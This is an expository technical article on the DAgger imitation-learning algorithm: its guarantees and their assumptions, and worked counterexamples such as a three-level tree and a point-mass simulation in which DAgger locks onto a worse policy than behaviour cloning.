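# When DAgger Goes Wrong: Counterexamples to Imitation Learning by Dataset Aggregation

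## How DAgger works and what its guarantee promises

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the learner, learns to act by copying an expert. The expert may be a human driver, or a planning program too slow to use in practice. The learner learns a policy, a rule that takes in the current state (such as a camera image or a position in a game) and outputs an action (such as a steering angle or a button press). People use these methods when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. For example, most adults can demonstrate driving, but hardly anyone could write a formula that scores it.

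DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a standard imitation learning method. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, along with a proof that it finds a policy with good performance. Recent work still covers it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, counts it among three foundational approaches to deep imitation learning, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) considers it for agents built on language models. But DAgger can produce a policy that does badly at the task the expert demonstrated. The proof is sound, so these failures must come from its assumptions or from what it doesn't cover. Both are easiest to see from the simpler method that DAgger improves on.

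### Behaviour cloning and the price of small errors

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning. An expert performs the task, and an algorithm uses the recorded state-action pairs to fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the approach to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, in which a small neural network steered a vehicle from coarse camera images. It then describes a simpler version, in which a linear predictor steers a video-game car from the pixels on the screen. The car soon drives off the road. The usual explanations do not apply, since a linear predictor is adequate for this track, the error on held-out data is close to the training error, and a very large training set does not help.

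The learner's errors compound because its actions change its own inputs. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so nearly every recorded image is taken from there. Eventually the learner steers a little differently from the driver, and its next image is slightly off-center. The training data contain few such images, so the learner is more likely to err again and move further from the middle. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts is called covariate shift. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next.

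The feedback can also be more direct. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that takes its own previous action as an input. A human who was braking a moment ago is almost always braking now, so "repeat the last action" predicts the recorded data very well. When the learned policy drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to its next decision, and the car keeps braking.

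How much can this cost? Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a run, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. If errors were independent, the learner would make about $T\varepsilon$ of them. But an error at step $t$ may spoil every one of the $T-t$ steps that follow, and adding up those losses gives $\varepsilon(T-1) + \varepsilon(T-2) + \dots$, which comes to $\varepsilon T(T-1)/2$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result, which the DAgger paper restates as

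$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's, and $J$ is the total task cost of a run when each step costs between 0 and 1.

Some problems attain this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen, a sequence-prediction task in which each prediction takes the previous one as input, and give the exact expected number of mistakes: $\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 100 predictions, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. With 200 predictions it gives about 17.7, nearly four times as many as with 100.

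### The algorithm, on a small road

There are far too many possible states to collect the expert's answer for each one, and, as Bagnell points out, perhaps no policy the learner can represent would handle them all. The learner needs labels for the states it will actually reach, but those depend on a policy that does not exist yet. An earlier method, forward training, solves this by fitting a separate policy for each time step, using the states that the preceding policies lead to. This stops errors from compounding but requires $T$ policies, which is impractical for a long drive.

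DAgger fits a single policy over many rounds. In each round, the current policy acts, and the expert states what it would have done in every state the policy reached. DAgger adds these answers to those from earlier rounds, and the learning algorithm fits a new policy to the whole dataset. The expert's answers are used only for training, so the current policy's own actions, including its mistakes, determine which states it reaches.

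For example, suppose a car on a straight road makes 100 steering decisions per run, each "left", "straight" or "right". In the first round the expert drives, producing 100 records, all from the middle of the road and all labelled "straight". The policy fitted to them steers straight in every state. In the second round this policy drives. After 40 steps a gust of wind pushes the car to the right, and for the remaining 60 steps it runs along the right-hand edge, still steering straight. The expert labels the first 40 states "straight" and the last 60 "left", so the dataset now has 140 "straight" records and 60 "left" records. The retrained policy turns back from the right-hand edge, but perhaps too sharply, so in the third round the car crosses to the left-hand edge, where the dataset has no labels yet. The expert labels those states "right". After a few more rounds, the data cover the middle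 and both edges because the learner's own driving reached them.

Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting the middle of the road while it learns about the edges. It also makes each new batch a smaller fraction of the total than the last, so the policy changes less each round.

There is one optional refinement. During round $i$ the car can follow a mixture of the expert and the latest fitted policy,

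$$\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i ,$$

in which the expert's action goes to the wheel a fraction $\beta_i$ of the time. The first fitted policies are poor, and left to themselves they may spend whole runs in places that a better policy would never see. The usual choice is $\beta_1 = 1$, which means the expert drives the first round, and then either zero at once or a steady decay such as $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$. The theory requires that the average of the $\beta_i$ go to zero. With a human expert the mixture has a practical drawback: *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, and that experts then find it hard to give useful corrections.

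### The theorems

The task cost $C(s,a)$ measures what ultimately matters, such as the chance of leaving the road after action $a$ in state $s$. The imitation loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far the policy's action in state $s$ departs from the expert's. It might be the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match, or the squared difference between two steering angles. DAgger uses $\ell$ and has no access to $C$. The hope is that a policy with a small imitation loss will also have a small task cost.

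The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the algorithm commits to a policy, then learns the loss function for that round, which is the average imitation loss over $d_{\pi_i}$, the distribution of states that the driving policy $\pi_i$ visits. In symbols, $\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

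$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) - \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0 .$$

$\Pi$ is the policy class, the set of all policies the learner can represent. Retraining on all the data collected so far is the strategy called Follow-The-Leader, which has this property when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature everywhere).

The second term in that expression has a name of its own:

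$$\varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)] .$$

$\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the policy in the class that agrees best with the expert on the pooled states that all $N$ driving policies visited.

The first theorem of Ross and colleagues concerns imitation loss alone. Suppose the loss is bounded and strongly convex, the mixing weights shrink geometrically, each round yields unlimited data, and the number of rounds is of order $T$ up to logarithmic factors. Then some policy $\hat\pi$ among those that DAgger fitted satisfies

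$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi)] \le \varepsilon_N + O(1/T).$$

On the states it visits *itself*, that policy disagrees with the expert hardly more than $\varepsilon_N$. The argument is short. By the no-regret property the losses of the successive policies, each on its own states, average at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and the smallest of a set of numbers is never above their average. (The mixing adds a term, since a car that the expert sometimes steers does not visit quite the states the learner would visit alone. The term fades as $\beta_i$ does.)

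Relating imitation loss to task cost requires one more quantity, recoverability, written $u$. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert acts from then on. Recoverability is an upper bound on how much this raises the cost-to-go, the total task cost still to come, compared with the expert acting throughout. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of notes on a lecture by Bagnell, compares a walker on a wide flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Even if both misstep one time in ten, $u$ is small on the field and enormous on the ridge.

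With $u$ in hand, and with an imitation loss that is at least as large as the 0-1 loss, the main theorem states that after a number of rounds of order $uT$ (again up to logarithms) some policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

The learner's task cost is at most the expert's, plus $u$ times $T$ times $\varepsilon_N$, plus a constant. The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then gives the learner the first decision, then the first two, and so on until the learner makes all $T$. Each handover matters only if the learner and the expert would act differently, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon_N$ or a little more, and then it raises the task cost by at most $u$.

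For a run of 100 steps with $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$ and $u = 2$, the main term is 0.2. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is about 100 and the term is 10, the same as the behaviour cloning bound at that error rate, so DAgger's advantage in this theorem comes entirely from $u$ being small.

The definition of $\varepsilon_N$ is easy to misread. It is an average over the states that this particular training run visited, so it can't be known until the run is over. A different starting policy or different mixing weights would lead to different states and a different $\varepsilon_N$. The comparison policy inside the minimum is evaluated on these states without ever driving. If it drove, it might visit quite different states and agree with the expert perfectly there. So $\varepsilon_N$ can be large even when the class contains an excellent driver, and the bound can hold while the learned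 policy is bad. Bagnell says that either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies matches the expert well, which seems the right way to think of the guarantee.

### The go-kart experiment

The best-known evidence in the original paper comes from Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The track floats in space, and a kart that falls off reappears at the centre of the track, so falls per lap are a natural task cost. A human labelled each image with the correct steering, a joystick value between −1 and 1. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the policy adjusted the steering five times a second using a linear function of the pixels in a 25-by-19 image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images.

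Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from an error. Bagnell says it failed about three or four times per lap. SMILe, an older interactive method that ends with a random mixture of policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. It minimised squared error in steering, which doesn't measure falls, but in this case low steering error did go with staying on the track.

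Two further experiments suggest that DAgger helps less when actions hardly affect later inputs, because there is little covariate shift to correct. In Super Mario Bros., where stages are about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from well back, so the data held no example of getting free. DAgger's policies also got stuck during training, but the expert labelled those situations and the policies learned to escape. They travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage without mixing after the first round, and 3,030 with $\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$. Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to the many near-identical early records of Mario stuck in one place. In handwriting recognition, where the only feedback is that each guessed letter helps to predict the next, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

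The theorem does more to explain why DAgger is sensible than to predict how well it will do in 20 rounds, the number used in the kart experiment. With a fixed number of runs per round, the finite-data version requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. If a lap of the kart track is 1,000 decisions, that is a million rounds even at $u = 1$, and the sharper analysis hoped for in the paper would still require thousands. These numbers are a good deal smaller if $T$ is read more generously, as the time over which a single mistake continues to matter.

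### How much of the advantage over cloning survives

Later theory has weakened the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. It assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the policy class contains a perfect copy of the expert (the realizable case), and that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, as nearly all practical policies do. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows only linearly with the length of the task. The central observation is that the learner and the expert produce the same run until their first disagreement, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. An analysis that counts whole runs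 with a disagreement, rather than single steps, therefore doesn't need to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the learner's.

They also prove that no interactive method can beat this in general under the same assumptions, even when $u = 1$. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a variant of DAgger needs no more data than behaviour cloning, even without recoverability. An earlier analysis of a different version had given a worse figure.

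DAgger can still be worth using. Foster and colleagues do not thoroughly treat the misspecified case, in which no policy in the class matches the expert, and Spencer and colleagues argue that this is the case that matters. On their account, cloning is enough when the class contains the expert, as they found it does in the common benchmarks. When the class does not contain the expert and the learner can reach states the expert never visits, the learner has to query the expert further. In a middle regime, the expert visits every state at least occasionally, and a good simulator can replace those further queries. The kart fits the misspecified case, since a linear function of a few hundred pixels can drive the track but presumably cannot reproduce a human's steering exactly. This is a problem for anyone relying on the guarantee, because interaction has its clearest provable advantage when the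 policy class cannot match the expert, and in that case $\varepsilon_N$ need not go to zero however long training lasts.

### What the promise depends on

The policy class must be able to fit the expert's labels on the states visited during training, including those from bad early runs. If it cannot, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Bagnell considers it generally far too strict to assume that the class contains the expert, so some error normally remains.

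The *expert* must also be able to recover from mistakes. The quantity $u$ is defined as if the expert takes over after one wrong action, but nobody takes over at deployment.

The guarantee also implicitly assumes that the expert and the learner have the same information, since $\pi(s)$ and $\pi^*(s)$ are functions of the same state $s$. If the expert sees more, two situations that look identical to the learner can carry different labels, and no policy in any class can fit both. The Mario experiment violated this condition because the expert was a planner with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the image. Violating a condition of the theorem removes the guarantee but does not make failure certain, and DAgger still did well in that experiment.

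The labels must be faithful, meaning that the expert labels each state with the action it would take there. A program gives the same answer whether or not it holds the controls, but a person naming steering angles for a car that ignores them may not name the angles they would use when driving. The theorem compares the learner with whatever policy the labels describe, so it does not guarantee good driving if that policy drives badly.

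The final step is to choose a policy from the sequence. The theorem guarantees that the sequence contains a good one, but it need not be the last. Ross and colleagues return either the policy that does best on validation data or one drawn at random from the sequence, for which the guarantee also holds. Bagnell reports that taking the last policy is often good enough in practice. He adds that, in experience so far, the method tends to work even with learning algorithms that have no proven no-regret property, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

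When DAgger yields a bad policy, the fault may lie in the loss, the training or the labels. If the policy is bad even though it minimises the imitation loss, the loss ranks policies wrongly for the task, and more data and better optimisation will not help. If training missed the minimum, perhaps because the sequence of policies never settled or because someone kept the wrong policy from it, a policy with a lower loss was available. If the labels were wrong, the learner faithfully copied something the expert would not have done. Telling the first two cases apart requires specifying which states the loss is measured on. A policy can have the lowest loss in its class on the pooled training data but not on the states it visits itself, and Ross and colleagues set out to minimise the loss on the states the policy visits.

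## A two-action example in which DAgger settles on the worse policy

DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies and keep it however long training lasts, even when the expert labels every state correctly. A problem with three decisions shows this. A robot starts at the top, or root, of a tree and goes down three levels, choosing left or right at each. The branches carry rewards, and the expert always chooses the branch with the larger one. This means going left at the root and everywhere in the left half of the tree, and right everywhere in the right half.

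The learner's policy class contains only "always left" and "always right", so it has to choose the same direction in every state. At the root, a robot that tries to go left ends up in the right half with probability $\mu$, while one that tries to go right always succeeds. Every move below the root works as intended.

### Why the worse policy confirms itself

Let the imitation loss be the number of times in a run that the learner disagrees with the expert. Under "always left", the robot usually reaches the left half and agrees with the expert at every step. With probability $\mu$ it slips into the right half, where it goes left twice although the expert would have gone right both times. Under "always right", the robot disagrees with the expert at the root and agrees from then on. The expected losses are

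$$J(\text{left}) = (1-\mu)\cdot 0 + \mu\cdot 2 = 2\mu, \qquad J(\text{right}) = 1 ,$$

so "always left" is better whenever $\mu$ is below 1/2. From here on $\mu$ is 1/4, which makes the losses 0.5 and 1. If each wrong turn also costs one unit in the task, these are the task costs too.

Each expert demonstration produces three labels. With probability 3/4 the robot doesn't slip and the labels are L, L, L. With probability 1/4 it slips and they are L, R, R. Since each policy chooses one direction everywhere, fitting a policy means choosing the more common label. An average demonstration contains $3-2\mu = 2.5$ L labels and $2\mu = 0.5$ R labels, so behaviour cloning is certain to pick "always left" in the end.

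DAgger starts from a few demonstrations and then lets the fitted policy act. Suppose it has one demonstration, in which the robot slipped. R labels outnumber L labels two to one, so in the next round the robot goes right at the root. The expert labels the root L, because the robot should have gone left, and the next two states R, because going right is best in the right half. R now leads four to two, and after ten such rounds it leads 22 to 11.

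Every run therefore contains the correction the robot needs and two labels for the other action, which outnumber it. All three labels are right, but the last two are for a part of the tree where the robot should rarely be, and the learner cannot apply them there without also applying them at the root. After 100 rounds, the expert would have to give 34 demonstrations without a slip to reverse the majority.

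"Always right" has the lowest loss in its class on the pooled training data. However, its loss on the states it visits is 1, whereas "always left" would have a loss of 0.5 on the states that it visits. DAgger was designed to minimise a policy's loss on the states that policy visits, so training has failed to reach the minimum.

### How likely the lock-in is

If the robot slips in $k$ of $m$ opening demonstrations, there are $2k$ R labels and $3m-2k$ L labels, so R is the majority label when $k/m$ exceeds 3/4. With one demonstration, this has probability 1/4. With two, the robot must slip in both, which has probability 1/16.

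A run that starts on "always left" can also flip later, because the robot may slip again while the learner is acting. Let $D$ be the number of L labels minus the number of R labels. Each run of "always left" raises $D$ by 3 with probability 3/4 and lowers it by 1 with probability 1/4. Once $D$ is negative, the robot goes right in every run and $D$ falls by 1 each time, so there is no way back. Let $q$ be the probability that $D$ ever falls one step below its current value. Either it falls at once, or it first rises by 3 and then has to fall by four steps, so

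$$q = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 q^4 ,$$

and the solution below 1 is about 0.253. This is also the total probability of lock-in from a single demonstration, if each round consists of one run and ties go to "always left". Nearly all of it comes from the first demonstration. (If ties go to "always right", the total is about 26.2%.) The same calculation for other numbers of demonstrations gives the following.

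| Opening demonstrations | "Always right" wins at once | "Always right" wins at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.05% |

The middle column rises at five demonstrations because R can then win by eight labels to seven after four slips, whereas with four demonstrations it needs a slip in every one.

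The tree comes from a proof that, for some environment and policy class, cloning converges to the best policy with probability 1, while DAgger, started from $m$ demonstrations, converges to a worse one with probability at least $ce^{-m}$, where $c$ is a constant. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a much larger risk. In this example, the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for coin tosses, shows that the chance that R wins at the outset is at most $3^{-m/2}$, which is less than one in 59,000 with 20 demonstrations.

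So DAgger is unlikely to fail on this particular tree if it starts with a few dozen demonstrations. This weakens the example as a practical warning, but the argument depends on the slip probability and on the initial demonstrations being independent. Twenty demonstrations from one driver on one wet afternoon, for example, may all include the same slip.

Mixing the expert's actions with the learner's reduces the risk but does not remove it. The proof covers DAgger without mixing, but the researchers note that a similar result holds with it. With the usual decay $\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$ and one run per round, the probability that the expert never makes the root decision after the first round is $\frac12\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac78\cdots$, or about 0.29. In that case, an unlucky first demonstration locks in the worse policy as before, so the overall risk from one demonstration is at least 7%.

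Continued expert demonstrations do fix the problem. A full demonstration raises $D$ by 2 on average, and a run of "always right" lowers it by 1. If more than a third of all runs are demonstrations, $D$ drifts upward and the learner eventually settles on "always left". But DAgger's theory requires the expert's share of control to go to zero.

### The guarantee still holds

None of this contradicts the theorems of Ross and colleagues. In the tree a run has $T=3$ decisions, and the expert never makes a wrong turn, so the expert's task cost is 0. One wrong turn followed by the expert's own choices costs 1, so the recoverability $u$ is 1. After lock-in, the best policy on the pooled states is "always right", which disagrees with the expert at one state in three. So $\varepsilon_N$ approaches 1/3, and the main term of the bound is

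$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N = 1\cdot 3\cdot \tfrac13 = 1 ,$$

which is exactly the task cost of "always right". On a luckier run DAgger settles on "always left", $\varepsilon_N$ approaches 1/6, and the same term is 0.5. The problem, the expert and the policy class are identical in the two cases. Only the luck of the first demonstrations differs, and the bound is correct in both.

The corresponding bound for cloning is $T^2\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ measured on the expert's states, which gives $9\cdot\frac16 = 1.5$ for "always left". Someone who compared the two guarantees after an unlucky start would choose DAgger, because 1 is less than 1.5, and would end up with twice the cost.

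The no-regret property doesn't help detect this failure either. DAgger's regret is zero because "always left" would disagree with the expert twice per run on the states the learner visited. Ross and colleagues recommend using validation to select the best policy from the sequence, but this doesn't help after an unlucky start, because every policy fitted since then is "always right". It would help in the much rarer runs that begin on the left and later switch to the right.

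*On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) splits a policy's loss on its own states into its loss on the training data and a remainder due to covariate shift. For the locked-in policy, the remainder vanishes because almost all the training states are its own. DAgger has removed the covariate shift, but the policy still has a loss of 1, all of it on the training data.

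Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, treat this as a limit of the whole framework, including later methods built on the same reduction. "Agnostic" means that the policy class need not contain the expert. They note that one usually has little control over the term corresponding to $\varepsilon_N$, and they give a two-policy problem in which *every* no-regret sequence ends up mostly on the worse policy, however training starts. One policy copies the expert's first move but cannot handle what follows, and the other avoids that situation at a small cost. Their proof uses a loss based on the expert's cost-to-go, so the failure can occur even with a loss that reflects the task more closely than plain disagreement does. In the tree, by contrast, "always left" is also a stable result, and a better start is enough to reach it.

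### A fork in the road

The same researchers illustrate the tree with a racing car that moves at constant speed and chooses only between left, right and straight on. The road forks into a paved branch and a muddy track with obstacles. After a few imperfect demonstrations, the first fitted policy takes the muddy track, and the expert marks that choice as wrong. But from then on the policy may do just what the expert would do on a muddy track, in which case it agrees with the expert nearly all the time and has low regret. It is still a bad policy, because the car should be on the paved road.

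If a lap has 1,000 decisions and the fork is one of them, the mistake adds only 0.001 to the average imitation loss. The recoverability term $u$ should reflect how important the mistake is. Taking the muddy track may lead to a large loss even if the expert drives the rest of the lap, so $u$ is large and the guarantee is weak. Spencer and colleagues note that in any environment with hard branches between good and bad paths, the possible loss from one mistake has no useful limit, because optimal driving afterwards cannot make up for it.

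Lock-in requires that the learner be unable to both turn correctly at the fork and drive well on mud, and the illustration doesn't show why that would be so. A learner that can recognise the fork could learn to do both, and the expert's label there would be enough to correct its turn. The tree rules this out by construction. For a real car with a modern neural network, we would need a reason to expect the same limitation, such as the fork looking like many other bends in the camera image.

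The most important reply to the example is that this kind of lock-in depends on misspecification. If the class also contained a policy that goes left at the root and then follows the expert in each half, that policy would fit every label perfectly. DAgger would choose it after any sequence of runs that covered both halves, even if the early runs were unlucky.

### Simulations with simple and flexible learners

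A policy class can be misspecified even when it is richer than two constant policies. The researchers also simulated a point that moves on a plane under a force. It starts at rest at $(-15,-10)$ and has 35 time steps to reach a goal at the origin. Its mass is 1 over most of the plane, but 4 in a region on the far side of the goal, where both coordinates exceed 12, so the same force changes its velocity only a quarter as much there. The expert uses one linear rule for the force where the mass is 1 and another where it is 4, each computed by a standard method of control theory. The learner can use only a single linear rule, which it fits by least squares.

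The expert's runs stay in the first region, where one linear rule is enough. Averaged over 200 trials, the cloned policy reached the expert's performance, but DAgger did not. DAgger's policies moved the point into the heavy region, where the expert's correct labels followed a different rule, so the learner had to fit a single rule to labels from both regions. Because DAgger keeps all its data, the labels from the heavy region continued to shift the fit away from the rule that the task required.

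This result is in one way more troubling than the tree example. The learner could copy the expert perfectly on every state that matters for the task, but DAgger's own data collection made the learning problem too hard. Recovering from mistakes can demand more of a policy than doing the task properly. The researchers designed the environment to make recovery harder, though, so the result shows that this failure can happen with an ordinary linear learner but doesn't show how often it does.

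In their simulations on 100 grid worlds, by contrast, DAgger did better than cloning when both used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates actions by flat boundaries. With deep decision trees, which can represent far more complicated policies, both methods reached the expert's performance. When the researchers gave each expert label a 0.3 probability of being replaced by a random one, both methods needed more data but still converged at about the same rate.

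With a restricted learner, DAgger can do better or worse than cloning. It does better in the grid worlds because the learner's unavoidable errors lead it to new states, and labels from those states improve the policy it can represent. It does worse in the tree and in the plane because fitting the new labels interferes with fitting the ones the task depends on. When the policy class is misspecified, the outcome depends on whether a single policy in the class can handle both the expert's usual states and the states reached by mistake.

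Laskey concludes that interaction generally helps restricted learners. If the policy class cannot represent the expert, the learner will end up in states far from the expert's, so it needs labels there. With a more expressive class and enough data, a learner trained on demonstrations alone can come close to the expert's distribution of states. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and the grid worlds support it. The tree and the plane are exceptions, because the learner is restricted but the extra labels do harm.

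### When interaction is worth its cost

Collecting labels interactively takes more effort than recording demonstrations, because someone has to run unfinished policies, possibly on real machines, and keep an expert available throughout. People also find it hard to give good corrections to a robot they are not controlling. It therefore helps to know when the extra labels are likely to be worth the effort.

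Spencer and colleagues tested cloning in the easiest of their three regimes, where the policy class contains the expert. They trained cloned policies on seven common simulated tasks, using 25 expert runs for each. Benchmarks like these leave an interactive method almost nothing to improve, because cloning already does about as well as the expert. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole, the cloned policy matched the expert's score of 500. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. The weakest result was on the four-legged Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, but the scores there varied so much that even this gap is hard to interpret.

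For the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", they bound the cost of cloning. The expert visits every state at least occasionally there, so the ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit a state has an upper limit, $C$. Cloning then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon) .$$

If $C$ is 4, the first term is four times DAgger's, which may be acceptable in exchange for never calling the expert back. Their method, ALICE, aims to remove the factor $C$ as well. It runs the learner in a simulator, estimates which states it visits too often or too rarely, and reweights the recorded demonstrations accordingly.

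Reweighting would not prevent lock-in, however. In the tree, "always right" reaches the right half in every run and the expert reaches it in a quarter of runs, so demonstrations from that half get a weight of 4. On average, a reweighted demonstration then contributes one vote for L at the root, nothing from the left half, and $\frac14\cdot 4\cdot 2 = 2$ votes for R from the right half. This gives R the same two-to-one majority as in DAgger, even though the expert was asked for no new labels. Lock-in comes from judging policies on the states that the current policy visits, regardless of how those states are labeled.

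The tree belongs to the hard regime, where Spencer and colleagues consider further queries to the expert necessary. If a robot following "always left" slips, it goes on to a state that the expert never reaches. Yet cloning is certain to find the better policy on this tree, and DAgger is not. This is compatible with the need for interaction, which concerns the worst problem in a regime. It does not imply that interaction helps in every problem, or that a policy trained with it will be good.

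Foster and colleagues' experiments are consistent with their result that cloning can work well on long tasks when the policy class contains the expert. With a simulated walker, they put total rewards on a common scale and found that the gap between the cloned policy and the expert changed little across runs of 50 to 500 steps. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so the class contained the expert. When a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets correctly, longer sequences did make cloning worse, which they attribute to the expert's policy becoming more complicated.

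Their result is much weaker when the class is restricted. If the best available policy disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's states, and per-step costs can reach 1, their guarantee for ordinary cloning again contains a term of order $T^2\varepsilon$, which they state is tight in general. They obtain a better bound only under a stricter measure of how well the class fits the expert's complete runs.

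They also construct a problem with only two decisions in which DAgger needs far less data than cloning. The expert's first decision is random and follows a very complicated pattern, while the second is simple and can make up for any error in the first. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, but DAgger can get the first decision wrong, visit the resulting state, and learn the easy correction there. In the example of the point on the plane, by contrast, recovery was the hard part. When recovering is easier to learn than avoiding the mistake, interaction has a clear advantage whatever the length of the task.

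Another of their examples bears more directly on lock-in. It contains a state in which the expert's label would immediately reveal which of two policies is correct, but nothing leads the expert or DAgger to that state. A method that visits it deliberately needs only a few runs, while DAgger does no better than the usual limit for cloning. DAgger collects data wherever its current policy leads, and in the tree its policy leads only to the half where the data cannot correct it.

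The argument that cloning does not suffer from long tasks relies on the learner and the expert producing identical runs until their first disagreement. With continuous actions, the first disagreement usually comes at once, because two steering angles, for instance, hardly ever match exactly. The learner's performance then depends on whether the difference grows. For example, suppose the state is a number $x$ that becomes $2x+a$ after action $a$, and the expert always chooses $a=-2x$. Starting from 0, the expert stays at 0, so every recorded pair is $(0,0)$. A learner that always outputs 0.001 fits these data almost perfectly, but when it acts, its state after $t$ steps is $0.001\,(2^t-1)$, which exceeds 1,000 after 20 steps.

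More demonstrations would not help, since they would all be the same. A richer policy class would not help either, because the expert's rule is a simple linear one. But a single round of DAgger visits states away from 0, and the learner can infer the rule from the expert's labels there. This is probably the clearest kind of case for interaction, because the system amplifies small errors, the expert's runs contain no information about how to correct them, and the correction is easy to learn.

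When the class does not contain the expert, interaction can also reduce the number of labels needed. Li and Zhang show that the number of labels grows with $u^2T^2$ for an interactive algorithm on general policy classes, compared with $T^4$ for cloning. For $T=100$ and $u=2$ the ratio is 2,500. But these labels only bring the learner close to the best policy *on the states visited during training*, and in the tree that policy can be "always right". The algorithm also requires samples from a distribution covering all the states that any policy in the class might visit, which are hard to obtain in practice.

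Their more practical version, Bootstrap-DAgger, trains several policies in each round, each on a different random resample of the data, and lets the group choose the actions. They compared it with DAgger and cloning on four simulated robots. A group of five policies did better than both in every setting except one, where DAgger was about equal, and the differences were clearest when the learner's network was too small to copy the expert. An ordinary policy trained on the group's data kept the advantage, while a group trained on DAgger's data did barely better than DAgger, so the improvement came from the states where the learner collected labels. This suggests that following one fitted policy is a weak way of choosing states when the policy class is restricted, though it does not show that lock-in was holding DAgger back on these robots.

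Other methods provide some of DAgger's benefit with less effort. Laskey describes DART, which adds noise to the expert's controls during an ordinary demonstration, so the expert has to correct small errors while still in charge. In one study, people taught a robot to take an object from a cluttered shelf, and the policies trained with DART were more robust than those trained with plain cloning. In the numerical example above, such noise would move $x$ away from 0 and reveal the expert's rule without any interaction. DART also keeps the training data near the expert's path, which should limit the risk of filling the dataset with labels from the muddy track.

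Another option is to let the expert decide when to take over. In HG-DAgger, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes it, the expert takes control when the system enters an unsafe state and gives it back once the system is safe. Such methods tend to do well in experiments, even though long stretches of expert control can take the system far from the states the learner would reach by itself. In the tree, those stretches could break the lock-in because they bring the robot back to the left half. But the expert has to step in at the right moment, and an expert following the HG-DAgger rule would have no reason to take over on a muddy track that is slow but safe.

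## Training sequences whose last policy gets worse

In the tree example, DAgger converged to a bad policy. Training can also fail to converge, with each new policy doing worse than the one before. DAgger's guarantee holds for some policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last one, which practitioners usually keep.

Practitioners keep the last policy partly because finding the best one takes much more data. Comparing the 20 go-kart policies over 100 laps each would take 2,000 laps, a hundred times as many as training. If the comparison uses imitation loss instead of falls, the expert has to label those laps too. Cheng and Boots (2018) show in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* that, with $m$ samples in each of $N$ rounds, limited data add an error of order $1/\sqrt{mN}$ to the performance of the best policy. This error shrinks as training goes on, but picking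 out that policy adds another error of order $1/m$, which more rounds don't reduce. The remedy is to collect more data in every round, or to store all the policies and test them on a large new dataset at the end.

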